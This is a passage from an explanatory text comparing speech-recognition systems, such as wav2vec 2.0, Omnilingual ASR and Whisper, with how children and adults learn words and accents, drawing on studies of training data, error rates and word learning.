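| CONVEXLLM | at most 271,000 | 2.39 | 5.07 |
| Qwen2-Audio (Alibaba) | 520,000 | 2.29 | 4.96 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | 2 million | 1.76 | 3.93 |
| Kimi-Audio (Moonshot AI) | 13 million | 1.40 | 2.59 |
| MiMo-Audio (Xiaomi) | more than 100 million | 3.19 | 6.40 |

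The models' hours of training audio differ by a factor of more than 20,000, and MiMo-Audio, which has the most, has the highest error rates. Its extra hours seem to have helped with other abilities, since it scored highest of the group on questions about sounds, music and speech. Among the other five models, error rates on the harder audiobooks fall as the hours rise, but only by half between 4,400 and 13 million hours.

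The smallest figures also leave out earlier training data. CONVEXLLM and Qwen2-Audio take their encoder from Whisper large-v3, so their totals should include the five million hours of audio used to train it. They also use language models already trained on huge amounts of text. Because the encoder is already trained, adapting it to a new task takes little speech, much as a person who already knows a language can learn a new accent quickly.

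Recognisers still differ in how they turn the encoder's output into text. Among the 86 systems that Srivastav and colleagues compared, those that paired a transformer decoder like Whisper's with a newer type of encoder had the lowest average error. Systems that use connectionist temporal classification, like Deep Speech 2, were less accurate but much faster, which matters for long recordings. The ranking covers long recordings and other languages because the top systems' results on short English clips had become too close to separate, as *Position* (2026) notes.

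Errors remain common outside such clips. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) contains recordings on many subjects, with natural background noise and some distant microphones. It excludes speech that people could not follow. Across twelve English subject areas, Google's Chirp 3 had error rates between 6.25 and 27.63 percent, and Microsoft's Azure recogniser between 7.79 and 28.56 percent. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that leading systems got only 0.8 to 2.5 percent of words wrong in ordinary dictation.

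When the speakers in that dictation test whispered, four of the systems left out 26 to 32 percent of the words, while the others left out at most 3 percent. For one of the four, Alibaba's Qwen, the cause was mostly a separate program that detects when someone is speaking and passes on only that sound. Making that program less strict cut Qwen's missing words from 32.2 to 5.7 percent. Training Qwen on a few hours of whispered speech, or a few million hours of ordinary speech, would not have fixed the problem.

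Other gaps do come from the training data. *Back to Basics* (2026) notes that most collections are recordings of working-age adults speaking fairly standard varieties, and finds that accuracy drops sharply for children, older people and people with strong accents. Older voices are often breathy, hoarse or trembling. Children have higher voices and irregular rhythm, and they often break off and start again.

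The youngest children are the hardest to transcribe. *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which recognisers trained on adults did much worse on children. *BabAR* (Lavechin, Bergelson and Levy, 2026) calls the recognition of phonemes in young children's speech "largely unsolved". The closest earlier system, trained on 4,300 hours of day-long family recordings, got about 60 percent of phonemes wrong in children between 11 months and four years old.

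To do better, Lavechin and colleagues assembled more than half a million short utterances by 560 children, only 388 hours in total, which researchers had transcribed phonetically by hand over decades. They used this speech to fine-tune several networks that had first been trained on untranscribed speech. The best network, first trained on 13,000 hours of recordings made around children, did substantially better than one first trained on 53,000 hours of adult speech. A review of 27 collections of children's speech for training recognisers found only one that included children under four.

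## wav2vec 2.0: recognition after ten minutes of transcribed speech

Lavechin and colleagues needed only 388 transcribed hours because their networks had already learned from thousands of hours of speech without transcripts. This kind of training had helped little in 2012, when extra untranscribed speech raised the share of correct sentences in voice-search experiments by only 0.2 percentage points. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) at Facebook's AI laboratory trained a network on 53,200 hours of audiobooks without transcripts, and then on ten minutes with transcripts. The network got 4.8 percent of the words wrong on clearly read audiobooks. Deep Speech 2 got 5.3 percent wrong on such recordings after training on 11,940 transcribed hours.

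The result also depended on a language model trained on books. Without it, the same network got 40.2 percent of the words wrong.

### Filling the gaps

Engineers usually condense a recording into frames with a fixed calculation before passing it to a network. wav2vec 2.0 takes the raw recording as input, and its first layers learn to condense it. They produce 49 lists of numbers for each second of sound, and each list covers 25 milliseconds.

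The program then hides about half of the lists by replacing each with the same filler. It hides them in stretches that average 300 milliseconds, slightly longer than an average word in English conversation. Neighbouring lists are so similar that when the program hides only single lists, the network can fill the gaps easily and learns little that helps with recognition.

A transformer takes in the whole sequence, gaps included, and makes a prediction for each hidden position. It can use the sound both before and after a gap. The larger of the two versions has 24 layers and 317 million parameters.

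Another part of the network converts the original lists, including the hidden ones, into pairs of entries, one from each of two tables. Each table has 320 entries, so there are 320 × 320 = 102,400 possible pairs. The network learns the entries during training, and a term in the loss pushes it to use all of them about equally often.

For each gap, the network has to pick the true piece out of 101 candidates. The 100 false ones come from other hidden positions in the same recording, so they have the same speaker, microphone and room, and the sound of the voice doesn't give the answer away. Training of this kind is called contrastive, because the network learns by telling a true item from false ones. The loss for one gap is

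loss = −ln [ exp(s_true / 0.1) / sum of exp(s / 0.1) over all candidates ]

Here s is the similarity between the network's prediction and a candidate. It runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other. Dividing s by 0.1 magnifies the differences between candidates. The fraction is the true piece's share of the total score, so the loss is low when the prediction is much more similar to the true piece than to any of the others.

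Suppose there are only three false pieces. The prediction has a similarity of 0.8 with the true piece and of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 with the false ones:

true piece: exp(8) = 2,981

false pieces: exp(6) = 403, exp(5) = 148, exp(1) = 3

share of the true piece = 2,981 / 3,535 = 0.84

loss = −ln(0.84) = 0.17

If all four similarities were equal, the share would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39. With 100 false pieces, a network that guessed at random would be right 1 percent of the time and have a loss of about 4.6. In a shortened training run, wav2vec 2.0 picked the right piece 62 percent of the time.

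Baevski and colleagues also tried using the original lists as the candidates, without the inventory. The network then picked the right piece more often, 78 percent of the time, but its error rate in recognising speech after fine-tuning rose from 8.0 to 8.6 percent. They suggest that the original lists carry traces of the speaker and the background noise, which make it easier for the network to spot the right piece without learning anything useful about speech.

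The researchers ran the pretrained network on recordings in which people had marked every phoneme, and found that many entries in its inventory occurred mainly with one phoneme. The network had not yet been trained on any transcripts. Räsänen compares this kind of learning with an infant's situation, since an infant can also keep predicting what comes next and compare the prediction with what it hears. wav2vec 2.0 uses the sound after a gap as well as before it to make its prediction, which an infant can't do, but other self-supervised networks use only past sound.

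After pretraining, the engineers dropped the guessing task and added a layer that outputs letters. They then fine-tuned the network on transcribed speech with connectionist temporal classification, the method that Deep Speech 2 used. The smallest set of transcribed speech was 48 recordings of about 12.5 seconds each. The first 10,000 of the 12,000 training updates on this set changed only the new layer.

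### Errors by transcribed and untranscribed hours

Baevski and colleagues varied both kinds of speech. They pretrained the larger network on either 960 or 53,200 hours without transcripts, and then fine-tuned it on between ten minutes and 960 hours with them. These are the error rates on clear audiobooks:

| Transcribed speech | With language model, 960 h untranscribed (%) | With language model, 53,200 h untranscribed (%) | No language model, 960 h untranscribed (%) | No language model, 53,200 h untranscribed (%) |
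|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.8 | 4.8 | 43.5 | 40.2 |
| 1 hour | 3.9 | 2.9 | 22.1 | 17.2 |
| 10 hours | 3.2 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 hours | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 960 hours | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

A network of the same design, trained without pretraining on 960 transcribed hours, had an error rate of 2.1 percent on clear audiobooks with the language model. The pretrained network did as well with 100 transcribed hours. With all 960 transcribed hours, pretraining on 53,200 hours lowered the error rate only to 1.8 percent on clear audiobooks, and from 4.6 to 3.3 percent on harder ones. So pretraining mainly reduced the need for transcripts.

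An hour of untranscribed speech reduced errors far less than an hour of transcribed speech. With 960 untranscribed hours and ten transcribed minutes, the error rate was 6.8 percent. Adding 52,000 untranscribed hours lowered it to 4.8 percent, while adding 50 transcribed minutes instead lowered it to 3.9 percent. The network needs at least a few transcripts because it cannot learn from untranscribed speech alone which letters go with which sounds.

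Engineers could already use untranscribed speech by having a first recogniser transcribe it, as Lamel's group had done. This works badly if the first recogniser is poor. With ten transcribed hours and the same 53,200 untranscribed ones, a 2020 version of this method had an error rate of 18.0 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for wav2vec 2.0. Pretraining avoids the problem because it doesn't need a first recogniser.

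The table counts each recording once, but the network went through the recordings many times. Judging by the size and number of its training steps, it processed the 53,200 hours about 30 times and the 960 hours about 700 times. A child hears each remark only once, although parents repeat some of what they say.

### What the language model contributed

Without a language model, most of the errors made by the network trained on ten minutes of transcribed speech were spelling mistakes. It wrote "al" for "all", "coud" for "could", "apon" for "upon" and "grate" for "great". With one hour of transcripts it still wrote "fud" and "heven". With ten hours, its most frequent mistakes were confusing words such as "in" and "and" and misspelling rarer words and names, such as "feeby" for "Phoebe".

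"Coud" and "apon" sound right when read aloud. The 40.2 percent error rate therefore makes the network look worse at recognizing sounds than it is, since English spelling is irregular and ten minutes of transcripts contain few of its exceptions. The language model, trained on the text of thousands of books, supplied the missing spellings and chose between real words that sound alike, such as "grate" and "great".

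The system also relied more on the language model when it had fewer transcripts. With a simple language model based on four-word sequences, the best weight for its score (the α in Deep Speech 2's formula) was 3.86 after training on ten minutes of transcribed speech and 1.57 after 960 hours.

Baevski and colleagues chose these weights by trying 128 settings on a separate set of transcribed recordings, which they also used to choose how fast the network should learn during fine-tuning. The experiment therefore used more than ten minutes of transcripts. Someone building a recogniser for a language with only ten minutes of transcripts would have to choose the settings another way, and would probably not have a large library of text either.

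### Other kinds of speech

The network was pretrained, fine-tuned and tested on audiobooks, and the language model was trained on books. The network therefore learned much less about other kinds of speech.

Lu, Shahin and Ahmed (2022), in *Improving Children's Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Self-supervised Adult Speech Representations*, tested the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 on children's speech, without a language model. The model had been pretrained and fine-tuned on 960 hours of adult audiobooks. Its error rate was 3.4 percent on clear adult reading, 31.9 percent on American children aged eight to ten talking to a computer tutor, and 68.3 percent on Italian schoolchildren speaking English.

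Fine-tuning on five hours of transcribed children's speech was enough to beat the adult version, even though the pretraining had included no children. With 112 hours of the tutor recordings, the error rate on that kind of speech fell to 19.2 percent. But the gain depended on how well the fine-tuning recordings matched the test recordings. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on 51 hours of another collection, in which children read from scripts. This version had a word error rate of 87.2 percent on the tutor recordings, far worse than the adult version. Fine-tuning on a small amount of speech can make a network better at one narrow kind of speech and worse at others.

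### Omnilingual ASR

Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have no large collection of transcribed speech, so a method that needs few transcripts matters more for them than for English. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of recognisers that Meta released in November 2025 for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had a recogniser.

The recognisers are built on wav2vec 2.0. Meta kept the training method, enlarged the network to about 6.5 billion adjustable numbers, and pretrained it on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. About 3.84 million of those hours were in 1,239 identified languages, and the language of the other 460,000 was unidentified. To keep the common languages from dominating, Meta sampled the rarer ones more often than their share of the hours.

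For fine-tuning, they gathered more than 100,000 hours of transcribed speech. They also paid people to record new speech in 348 languages, usually aiming for ten hours per language from ten speakers. The speakers answered open questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. Transcribing the answers was often hard, since many of the languages have no settled spelling and some transcribers wrote by hand for others to type up later.

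Keren and colleagues count wrong characters rather than wrong words, because not all writing systems separate words. Character error rates look better than word error rates. If a recogniser got 10 percent of characters wrong and the mistakes fell at random, about 41 percent of five-letter words would contain at least one mistake. Real mistakes cluster, so the true share is lower, but a transcript with 10 percent of its characters wrong is still rough.

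The largest model got an average of 3.1 percent of characters wrong for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, and 18.0 percent for the 546 languages with under ten hours. The error rate was below 10 percent for 1,077 of the 1,130 languages with at least ten hours, but for only 195 of the 546 with less.

These tests may overstate how well ten hours of transcripts would work for most languages, because the test recordings for most languages are high-quality, largely of religious texts, and made by a handful of speakers. After fine-tuning with the simpler letter-by-letter method, the largest network got 3.1 percent of characters wrong on these readings and 20.8 percent wrong on the newly commissioned recordings of people talking freely.

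Another experiment fine-tuned separate models for 11 languages, using five to ten hours of transcribed speech for each. The best model for Puno Quechua, a language of Peru, got about 1.5 percent of characters wrong. The best model for Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria, got 29 percent wrong with nearly as much speech. The number of hours is evidently a poor guide to how hard a language or its recordings will be to recognize.

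Meta's results also suggest how much the extra untranscribed speech helped. An earlier Meta network with about a billion adjustable numbers, pretrained on 491,000 hours of speech, got 10.2 percent of characters wrong across 102 languages. A network of the same size, pretrained on 4.3 million hours and fine-tuned in the same way on the same transcripts, got 8.9 percent wrong, so nearly nine times as much speech removed about an eighth of the errors. Enlarging the network to 6.5 billion numbers, with no more speech, lowered the error rate to 7.5 percent. Google's comparable system was pretrained on 12 million hours but had a smaller network, and Meta's best recogniser did slightly better on the same languages, with an error rate of 6.2 percent against 6.5.

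### A new language from ten examples

Fine-tuning takes computing power and expertise that most language communities don't have. One version of Omnilingual ASR can transcribe a new language without fine-tuning. The user supplies a few recordings in that language with their transcripts, along with the recording to be transcribed, and the network's adjustable numbers don't change.

To make this possible, the engineers placed five or ten other recordings in the same language, each with its transcript, before each recording that the network had to transcribe in training. Because the training covered so many languages, the network learned to work out from the examples how a language is written.

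Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages that they had left out of the transcribed training data. Half of them were languages with plenty of recordings. These are the average error rates:

| Method | Examples supplied | Characters wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-by-letter output, as in wav2vec 2.0 | 0 | 26.3 |
| Transformer that writes the text | 0 | 31.0 |
| Transformer trained to use examples | 5 | 17.6 |
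| Transformer trained to use examples | 10 | 14.4 |

Ten examples removed almost half the errors that the best system without examples made. The errors were again mostly in spelling. With German left out of training, a system without examples wrote "vas comt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next). With examples it wrote "was komt als nächstes", which is missing one letter.

The 14.4 percent is lower than the 18.0 percent for languages with up to ten hours of training data, but the two averages come from different languages and recordings, so they don't show that ten examples help more than several hours of transcripts. Keren and colleagues write that the method can't yet match a fully trained recogniser.

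The network also makes limited use of its examples. When the researchers supplied the test recording itself, with its correct transcript, as all five examples, copying would have given a perfect score. The network still got 10 to 16 percent of the characters wrong, depending on the collection, compared with 18 to 24 percent when the examples were random. A version trained without English wrote "encouriges" for "encourages", even though all five examples contained the correct spelling.

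It is uncertain how well the method would work for a language unlike any in its training data. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1600 languages*, Meta says the approach could in theory reach more than 5,400 languages. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, based on a related system that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language. Training that system on more languages improved its results on unseen ones, but the gain shrank to between two and five percentage points for languages from families missing from the training data. The paper concludes that "data quantity cannot overcome linguistic distance". Speech recognition is a different task and may depend less on whether languages are related, since unrelated languages can share many sounds.

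Meta released more accurate versions of the recognisers in December 2025, along with one that accepts recordings of any length, according to PyPI's *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library*. In September 2026 it released another transcription model, which can tell speakers and languages apart in real time (Bell, 2026, *Meta's new AI transcription model can distinguish between multiple speakers and languages*). *GigaAM Multilingual* (2026), which presents another pretrained network for neglected languages, notes that recent progress has been uneven and that the languages with the least data still lag behind.

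### Few transcripts, many hours

Counting only transcribed speech, wav2vec 2.0 needed about 70,000 times less data than Deep Speech 2, ten minutes instead of 11,940 hours, and made slightly fewer errors on clear audiobooks. This removes one of the clearest differences between recognisers and children. The few transcripts that wav2vec 2.0 still needs mostly teach it spelling, which children also have to be taught.

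The amount of audio moved in the opposite direction. By Moore's estimates, a person takes about thirty years to hear 53,200 hours of speech. Omnilingual ASR's 4.3 million hours would fill about 29 lifetimes, but they cover more than a thousand languages. Divided evenly among the 1,239 identified languages, they come to about 3,100 hours each, which is within the range of what children hear in their first three years, including overheard speech. The hours are actually divided very unevenly, and the network can apply what it learns from one language to others, which a child growing up with one language can't do.

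Pretraining also works with much less audio. When pretrained on 960 untranscribed hours instead of 53,200, the ten-minute system got 6.8 percent of the words wrong instead of 4.8. Most estimates of how much speech a child has heard by age three are higher than 960 hours, but the recordings were clear readings by adults, and a network trained on what children actually hear faces a harder task.

Removing the language model hurt recognition far more than removing 98 percent of the untranscribed speech. A child also learns which words exist and which tend to follow each other, but only from listening.

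## Learning a new spoken word from one hearing

People who know a language can learn a new word in it from very little speech. In *One-shot learning of generative speech concepts*, Lake, Lee and colleagues (2014) gave English speakers one recording of each of 20 Japanese words and asked them to identify one of those words when another person said it. The participants were wrong less than 3 percent of the time. The best program in the study was wrong 7.5 percent of the time when the two speakers were of the same sex and 21.8 percent when they were not. However, the program had learned from ten hours of speech, while the participants had been listening to people talk for decades.

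### Twenty Japanese words

The words had to be new to every participant, so the researchers recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk who knew no Japanese and used words from recordings of Japanese people reading news articles aloud. On each trial, a participant pressed buttons to hear 20 words of the same length and a target, which was one of those 20 words spoken by a different person. The participant then picked the word that matched the target. Random guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time.

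Participants could replay the recordings, so "one example" here means one recording rather than one hearing, and they did not have to remember the words. Each word appeared in only one trial, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right.

The researchers excluded eight of the 59 participants, for reasons such as technical problems or knowing Japanese. The rest were wrong 2.6 percent of the time when the two speakers were the same sex and 2.9 percent when they were not. Each participant answered five or ten trials, so these rates come from roughly 7 to 15 mistakes in all.

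Japanese was also a fairly easy language for English speakers, because its phonemes correspond roughly to a subset of English phonemes. English speakers would probably do worse on Hindi words that differed only in the consonants Werker and Tees used with infants.

### A program that builds words from units

The rival program is a hidden Markov model, like the older recognisers, but it has no dictionary or transcripts and learns only from ten hours of raw speech, about as much as a small child hears in two days to a week. It has to cut the speech into segments, group the segments by sound, and model each sound. Each step depends on the others, so the program starts from a rough guess and revises all three together over 10,000 rounds.

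The result is a set of 100 units that behave somewhat like phonemes. Each has a beginning, a middle and an end, and the program also learns which units tend to follow which. In the researchers' illustration, "a cat, a kite" becomes the units 17, 2, 15, 63, 17, 2, 10, 63. Repeated sounds get the same number, and only the vowels of "cat" and "kite" differ.

After this training the units stay fixed. Given one recording of a new word, the program finds the ten sequences of units that best explain it. It then calculates how probable the target recording would be if each sequence had produced it, and averages the results, giving more weight to the likelier sequences. Suppose there were only two sequences, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the target had a probability of 0.005 under the first and 0.001 under the second:

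score = 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0042

Real probabilities are far smaller, but the calculation is the same. The program repeats it in the opposite direction, from the target to the example, combines the two results, and chooses the word with the highest score.

The researchers trained one version on English newspaper readings and another on Japanese ones with every test word removed. For comparison, they used dynamic time warping, an old method that needs no training. It stretches and squeezes the timing of one recording to match another as closely as possible, then measures how different the sounds are.

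| Learner | Errors, speakers of the same sex (%) | Errors, speakers of different sexes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Program trained on Japanese | 7.5 | 21.8 |
| Program trained on English | 16.8 | 34.5 |
| Plain sound matching (dynamic time warping) | 19.8 | 43 |
| Program with scrambled units | at least 88.5 | at least 88.8 |

Lake and colleagues write that the Japanese-trained program came within 5 percent of human performance, which is true for speakers of the same sex, though the program made nearly three times as many errors as people did. When it had to match a word in a man's voice to the same word in a woman's, it made more than seven times as many. The researchers expected this because the program used a simple description of sound that differs a lot between male and female voices.

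The Japanese-trained program also had an advantage over the participants because it had learned from ten hours of Japanese, sometimes spoken by the same people as the test words. The researchers allowed this because children usually learn words from familiar people. The English-trained program was closer to the participants' situation, and with speakers of the same sex it beat plain sound matching by only three points. The language, the speakers or the recording conditions could each explain why ten hours of English helped so little, and the experiment can't separate them.

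To test whether the units mattered, the researchers replaced some of the units in each word with random ones, so that a quarter or a half of the sound belonged to the wrong unit. In another version, they trained the program with a single unit for all sounds. These versions all did little better than guessing. Lake and colleagues conclude that earlier learning isn't enough, and that a learner must also be able to build new words from parts it already has.

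The collapse is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because almost any program would fail with a quarter of its description of each word wrong, and time warping, which has no units, was right about 80 percent of the time. The gap between the Japanese-trained program and time warping is better evidence. It was 12 points for speakers of the same sex and 21 points for speakers of different sexes, where matching raw sound is least useful.

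### Saying the word

A second experiment tested whether people and programs could say a new word from one recording of it. Ten English speakers each listened to 20 Japanese words in a male voice and recorded their own versions, trying again until they were satisfied. The programs broke the same recordings into units and turned the units back into sound. They copied the length of each sound and the pitch from the original recording, because the model could not produce these itself.

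Thirty other English speakers then tried to match each version to one of 20 original recordings by women. They matched 76.8 percent of the human versions correctly, 57.6 percent of those from the Japanese-trained program, and 34.1 percent of those from the English-trained one. The program with a single unit scored 17 percent, above the 5 percent expected from guessing, probably because the copied timing and pitch helped listeners find the match.

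Several judges complained that the task was too hard, and some may have given up on the machine voices. The researchers therefore repeated the task with 45 new participants, each of whom heard only one kind of speech. The scores were 80.8 percent for people, 60 percent for the Japanese-trained program and 27.3 percent for the English-trained one.

### Remembering the word and what it means

In the Japanese test, the words had no meanings and listeners could replay the recordings at any time. A child learning a new word has to remember it and work out what it refers to. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested how much of this a three-year-old can do after hearing a word once in passing.

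The researchers used "chromium" as the name of a colour, olive green. At nursery school, a teacher pointed out two trays to a child and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could fetch the right tray by avoiding the red one, without having to notice the new word. Seven to ten days later, a different person tested what the child had learned.

When asked to pick the chromium one from nine colours, eight of the 19 children chose olive, as did six of 20 children who had never heard the word, perhaps because olive looked like the odd one out. The difference was not statistically reliable. The 19 children's other answers are better evidence that they had learned something about the word. One child called olive "crum". Eight of the 19 understood questions such as "Is cold a color?", and four of those eight said that chromium was a colour and that "tearval",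 a nonsense word, was not.

Ten weeks later the teachers used the word twice more, and the children improved. By then 67 percent of those with a stable name for olive had changed that name, compared with 27 percent of children who had never heard "chromium". Only one of the 19 could name the colour, pick it out and say that chromium was a colour word. Two treated "chromium" as another word for green. Others seemed to know that olive had a name of its own but couldn't remember it. The tests detected no learning in eight of the children.

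Carey and Bartlett called the quick first step in learning a word fast mapping and the slow completion extended mapping. About half the children in their study kept some information about the word for a week. People often cite the study as proof that children learn words from one example, but that is a stronger claim than the results support.

Even that depended on what they already knew. Children who knew nine or more colour words did no better than those who knew one to four, but children who knew none learned much more slowly. Carey and Bartlett cite a 1978 dissertation by Rice, who taught colour words to 11 children of the same age who knew none. These children needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" for red objects and 52 to say "green" for green ones. Learning to choose between the two words was harder. Four children had not managed it after 1,000 trials, and the others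 took 430 on average.

### Adjusting to an accent

Adults learn new words quickly, and they also get used to new pronunciations of familiar words. According to *From first encounters to longitudinal exposure*, native English speakers become faster and more accurate at understanding Spanish- or Mandarin-accented English after as few as 18 sentences.

*Linguistic Processing of Accented Speech Across the Lifespan* describes an experiment by Maye and others with an invented accent that shifted every vowel, so that "witch" became "wetch". After hearing a few minutes of the Wizard of Oz story in this accent, listeners accepted more such forms as real words, including words that were not in the story. Listeners seem to adjust mostly by using words they already know. If "the wicked wetch" can only mean one thing, the listener learns how this speaker says that vowel and can apply this to other words.

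This kind of learning has limits. *Experience and personality modulate pupillary responses* cites work in which listeners' adjustment often levelled off below what the best possible use of the evidence would give. *Regional and Foreign Accent Processing in English* found that accented words took longer to identify and that the delay didn't shrink with repeated exposure to the same accent. This conflicts with the finding that listeners get faster within 18 sentences. The paper's explanation is that exposure helps people understand accented words correctly but not more quickly.

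### What the single example rests on

Older children need fewer hearings than younger ones to learn a word. Frank measured the difference with checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The data cover 1,841 children between eight months and three years old who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had filled in the checklist at least three times.

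The model behind the analysis treats each word as a bucket and each hearing of it as a drop. The child has learned the word when the bucket is full. In the simplest version every drop is the same size. In Frank's version, called an accelerating accumulator, the drops can grow as the child gets older:

P(the child says the word) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

θ = ξ + κ × ln(t / 18) + ln(365)

Here δ is the word's difficulty, θ is the child's ability at t months of age, ξ is how efficiently that child learns, and 365 is roughly the number of waking hours in a month. If the acceleration κ is 1, each hearing counts the same at any age, and if it is larger, later hearings count for more.

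A worked example shows how much κ matters. Take a word that a child has a 10 percent chance of saying at 18 months, which is odds of 1 to 9. The formula multiplies those odds by (t / 18)^κ as the child grows. At 24 months this gives

κ = 1: (24/18)^1 × 1/9 = 0.148, or a 13 percent chance

κ = 10: (24/18)^10 × 1/9 = 17.8 × 1/9 = 1.97, or a 66 percent chance

| Age in months | Chance of saying the word, κ = 1 (%) | Chance of saying the word, κ = 10 (%) |
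|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 | 13 | 66 |
| 30 | 16 | 95 |
| 36 | 18 | 99 |

The child would reach a 50% chance of saying the word at thirteen and a half years old if κ is 1, and at 22 months if κ is 10.

The results for real children resembled the right-hand column, with best estimates of κ from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. When Frank fixed κ at 1, the model predicted learning ages as late as 254 months, or 21 years, for some words that toddlers say.

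Frank assumes that a child hears about 561,000 words a month. At that rate, a word that makes up one in 2,000 words of speech to children comes up about 5,000 times by 18 months, while one that makes up one in five million comes up four times by the third birthday. Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler who can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

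The ibex example is an everyday observation, and the checklist data stop at 36 months, but the same trend appears within the data. Children needed fewer hearings for the nouns, verbs and function words they learned later, and the pattern was clearest for nouns. The monthly total is uncertain because estimates of children's input vary so much, but a different total would raise or lower all the counts together and would not change the trend.

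Frank then looked for the same acceleration in small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on transcripts of conversations with children. Frank used 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to 24 million, which is about what a child hears by the age of three, and measured how much better the models predicted each word as the text increased. The equivalent of κ was about 1. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, whether the model had seen one million words or twelve, while children's returns increased as they learned.

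These models learned from text transcripts in which each word was already separated from the next and always spelled the same way, so the result doesn't show how a speech recogniser would behave. The measures also differ, because parents reported which words a child said, while the models had to predict words in a sentence. To check whether this difference in method explained the gap, Frank ran the models' calculation on the children's data, and the children's acceleration was still far higher.

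Part of the acceleration must come from growing up. Memory, speed of understanding and pronunciation all improve over the first three years, and pronunciation affects the results because the checklists record only what children say. Another possible cause is learning to learn, where the words a child knows make new ones easier to learn. A child who sees a cup and an unfamiliar tool and hears "whisk" can guess that it means the tool, because she already knows the word "cup". The teacher's "not the red one" gave the same kind of clue about "chromium".

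How much learning to learn contributes is unclear. Frank cites a 2009 analysis by Mitchell and McMurray, who found that if known words help children learn later ones, the vocabulary curve changes shape and timing, but this help can't create acceleration by itself. Frank's evidence also comes from how well a formula fits, not from an experiment that changed what the children knew. A change in what children hear is a less likely cause of the acceleration, because in four other sets of recordings, adults' rate of speech around children hardly changed between the ages of eight months and three years.

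### New words in current recognisers

Recognisers still have trouble with rare words, even after very large amounts of training. The usual remedy is to give the system a written list of the words. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, tested this with a version of Whisper. On YouTube recordings, it got 48.1 percent of the rare words wrong without a list, and 5.7 percent wrong with the right words on a list and an added component trained to use such lists.

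Long word lists make some recognisers less accurate. When Huber and Waibel added 250 irrelevant words to the list, the error rate of Whisper with the added component rose only to 6.7 percent, but that of VibeVoice-ASR, which is built on a language model, rose from 4.2 to 27.9 percent.

Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to have a system learn new words without being given the spelling, as people do. The system looks for places where the sound suggests one word but a language model rates another as much more likely. It treats each as a possible new word, stores five candidate spellings, and adjusts them when the word seems to come up again.

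The gains were modest. On the harder audiobooks, the system got 17.2 percent of the characters in new words wrong, compared with 20.2 percent for the same recogniser and language model without the learning step. This 15 percent reduction is the largest the paper reports. But the recogniser with no language model got 17.8 percent wrong, so most of the gain only offset errors that the language model had added. On clear audiobooks, the system with the learning step improved on the recogniser alone by about a tenth. The test included only words that came up at least twice, because the system can't benefit from learning a word that never comes up again.

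Recognising a word by its sound alone is closer to the Japanese test. *Enhancing Few-shot Keyword Spotting Performance through Pre-Trained Self-supervised Speech Models* (Gok, Buyuksolak and colleagues, 2025) deals with small devices that listen for a command chosen by the user. The researchers used a network based on wav2vec 2.0 to teach a smaller one. This raised the small network's accuracy from 33.4 to 74.1 percent when it had ten examples of each command and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The participants in the Japanese test were right 97 percent of the time with one example of each word, but they had nothing to reject, and the network had to be small enough for a battery-powered device.

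The largest models can attach a meaning to a sound after one example if the sound is easy to tell apart from others. In one test in *AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model hears a spoken digit, a percussive sound and another digit, and has to calculate the result. Each percussive sound stands for plus, minus or times, and the meanings change from one test to the next. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni was right 34 percent of the time with no examples, which is no better than guessing. With one solved example it was right 92 percent of the time, and with three it was almost always right. When the problem contained two percussive sounds, it was right 10 percent of the time even after five examples, again no better than guessing. Like Whisper, the model doesn't keep what it learned for the next request.

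### New accents and new voices

Giving a model examples along with the request also helps with accents. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal up to 12 spoken sentences with their transcripts (about 50 seconds of speech) before the sentence it had to transcribe. Across three collections of English recordings, this cut the error rate by an average of 1.2 percentage points, or about a fifth.

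A single example often raised the error rate. On non-native speakers it rose from 6.5 percent to 10.5 percent with one example, returned to 6.5 percent with three, and was 6.2 percent with twelve. On mostly native speakers it fell from 2.5 to 1.6 percent. Much of the improvement in the third collection came from one speaker, for whom the model got 63.9 percent of words wrong without examples and 41 percent with twelve. Roll and colleagues say the pattern resembles that of human listeners. The improvement does level off after six to ten sentences, but a person getting used to an accent has no transcript and has to work out the words from context.

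Progress has been greatest in imitating a voice. In 2014 Lake and colleagues wrote that their program could not produce speech that people would mistake for a human voice. Current systems can copy a stranger's voice from a few seconds of recording. With *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, the measured similarity to the original voice was 0.56 for a five-second sample and 0.64 to 0.67 for samples of 20 to 30 seconds. Longer samples ruined the output, and with two minutes the speech was almost unintelligible.

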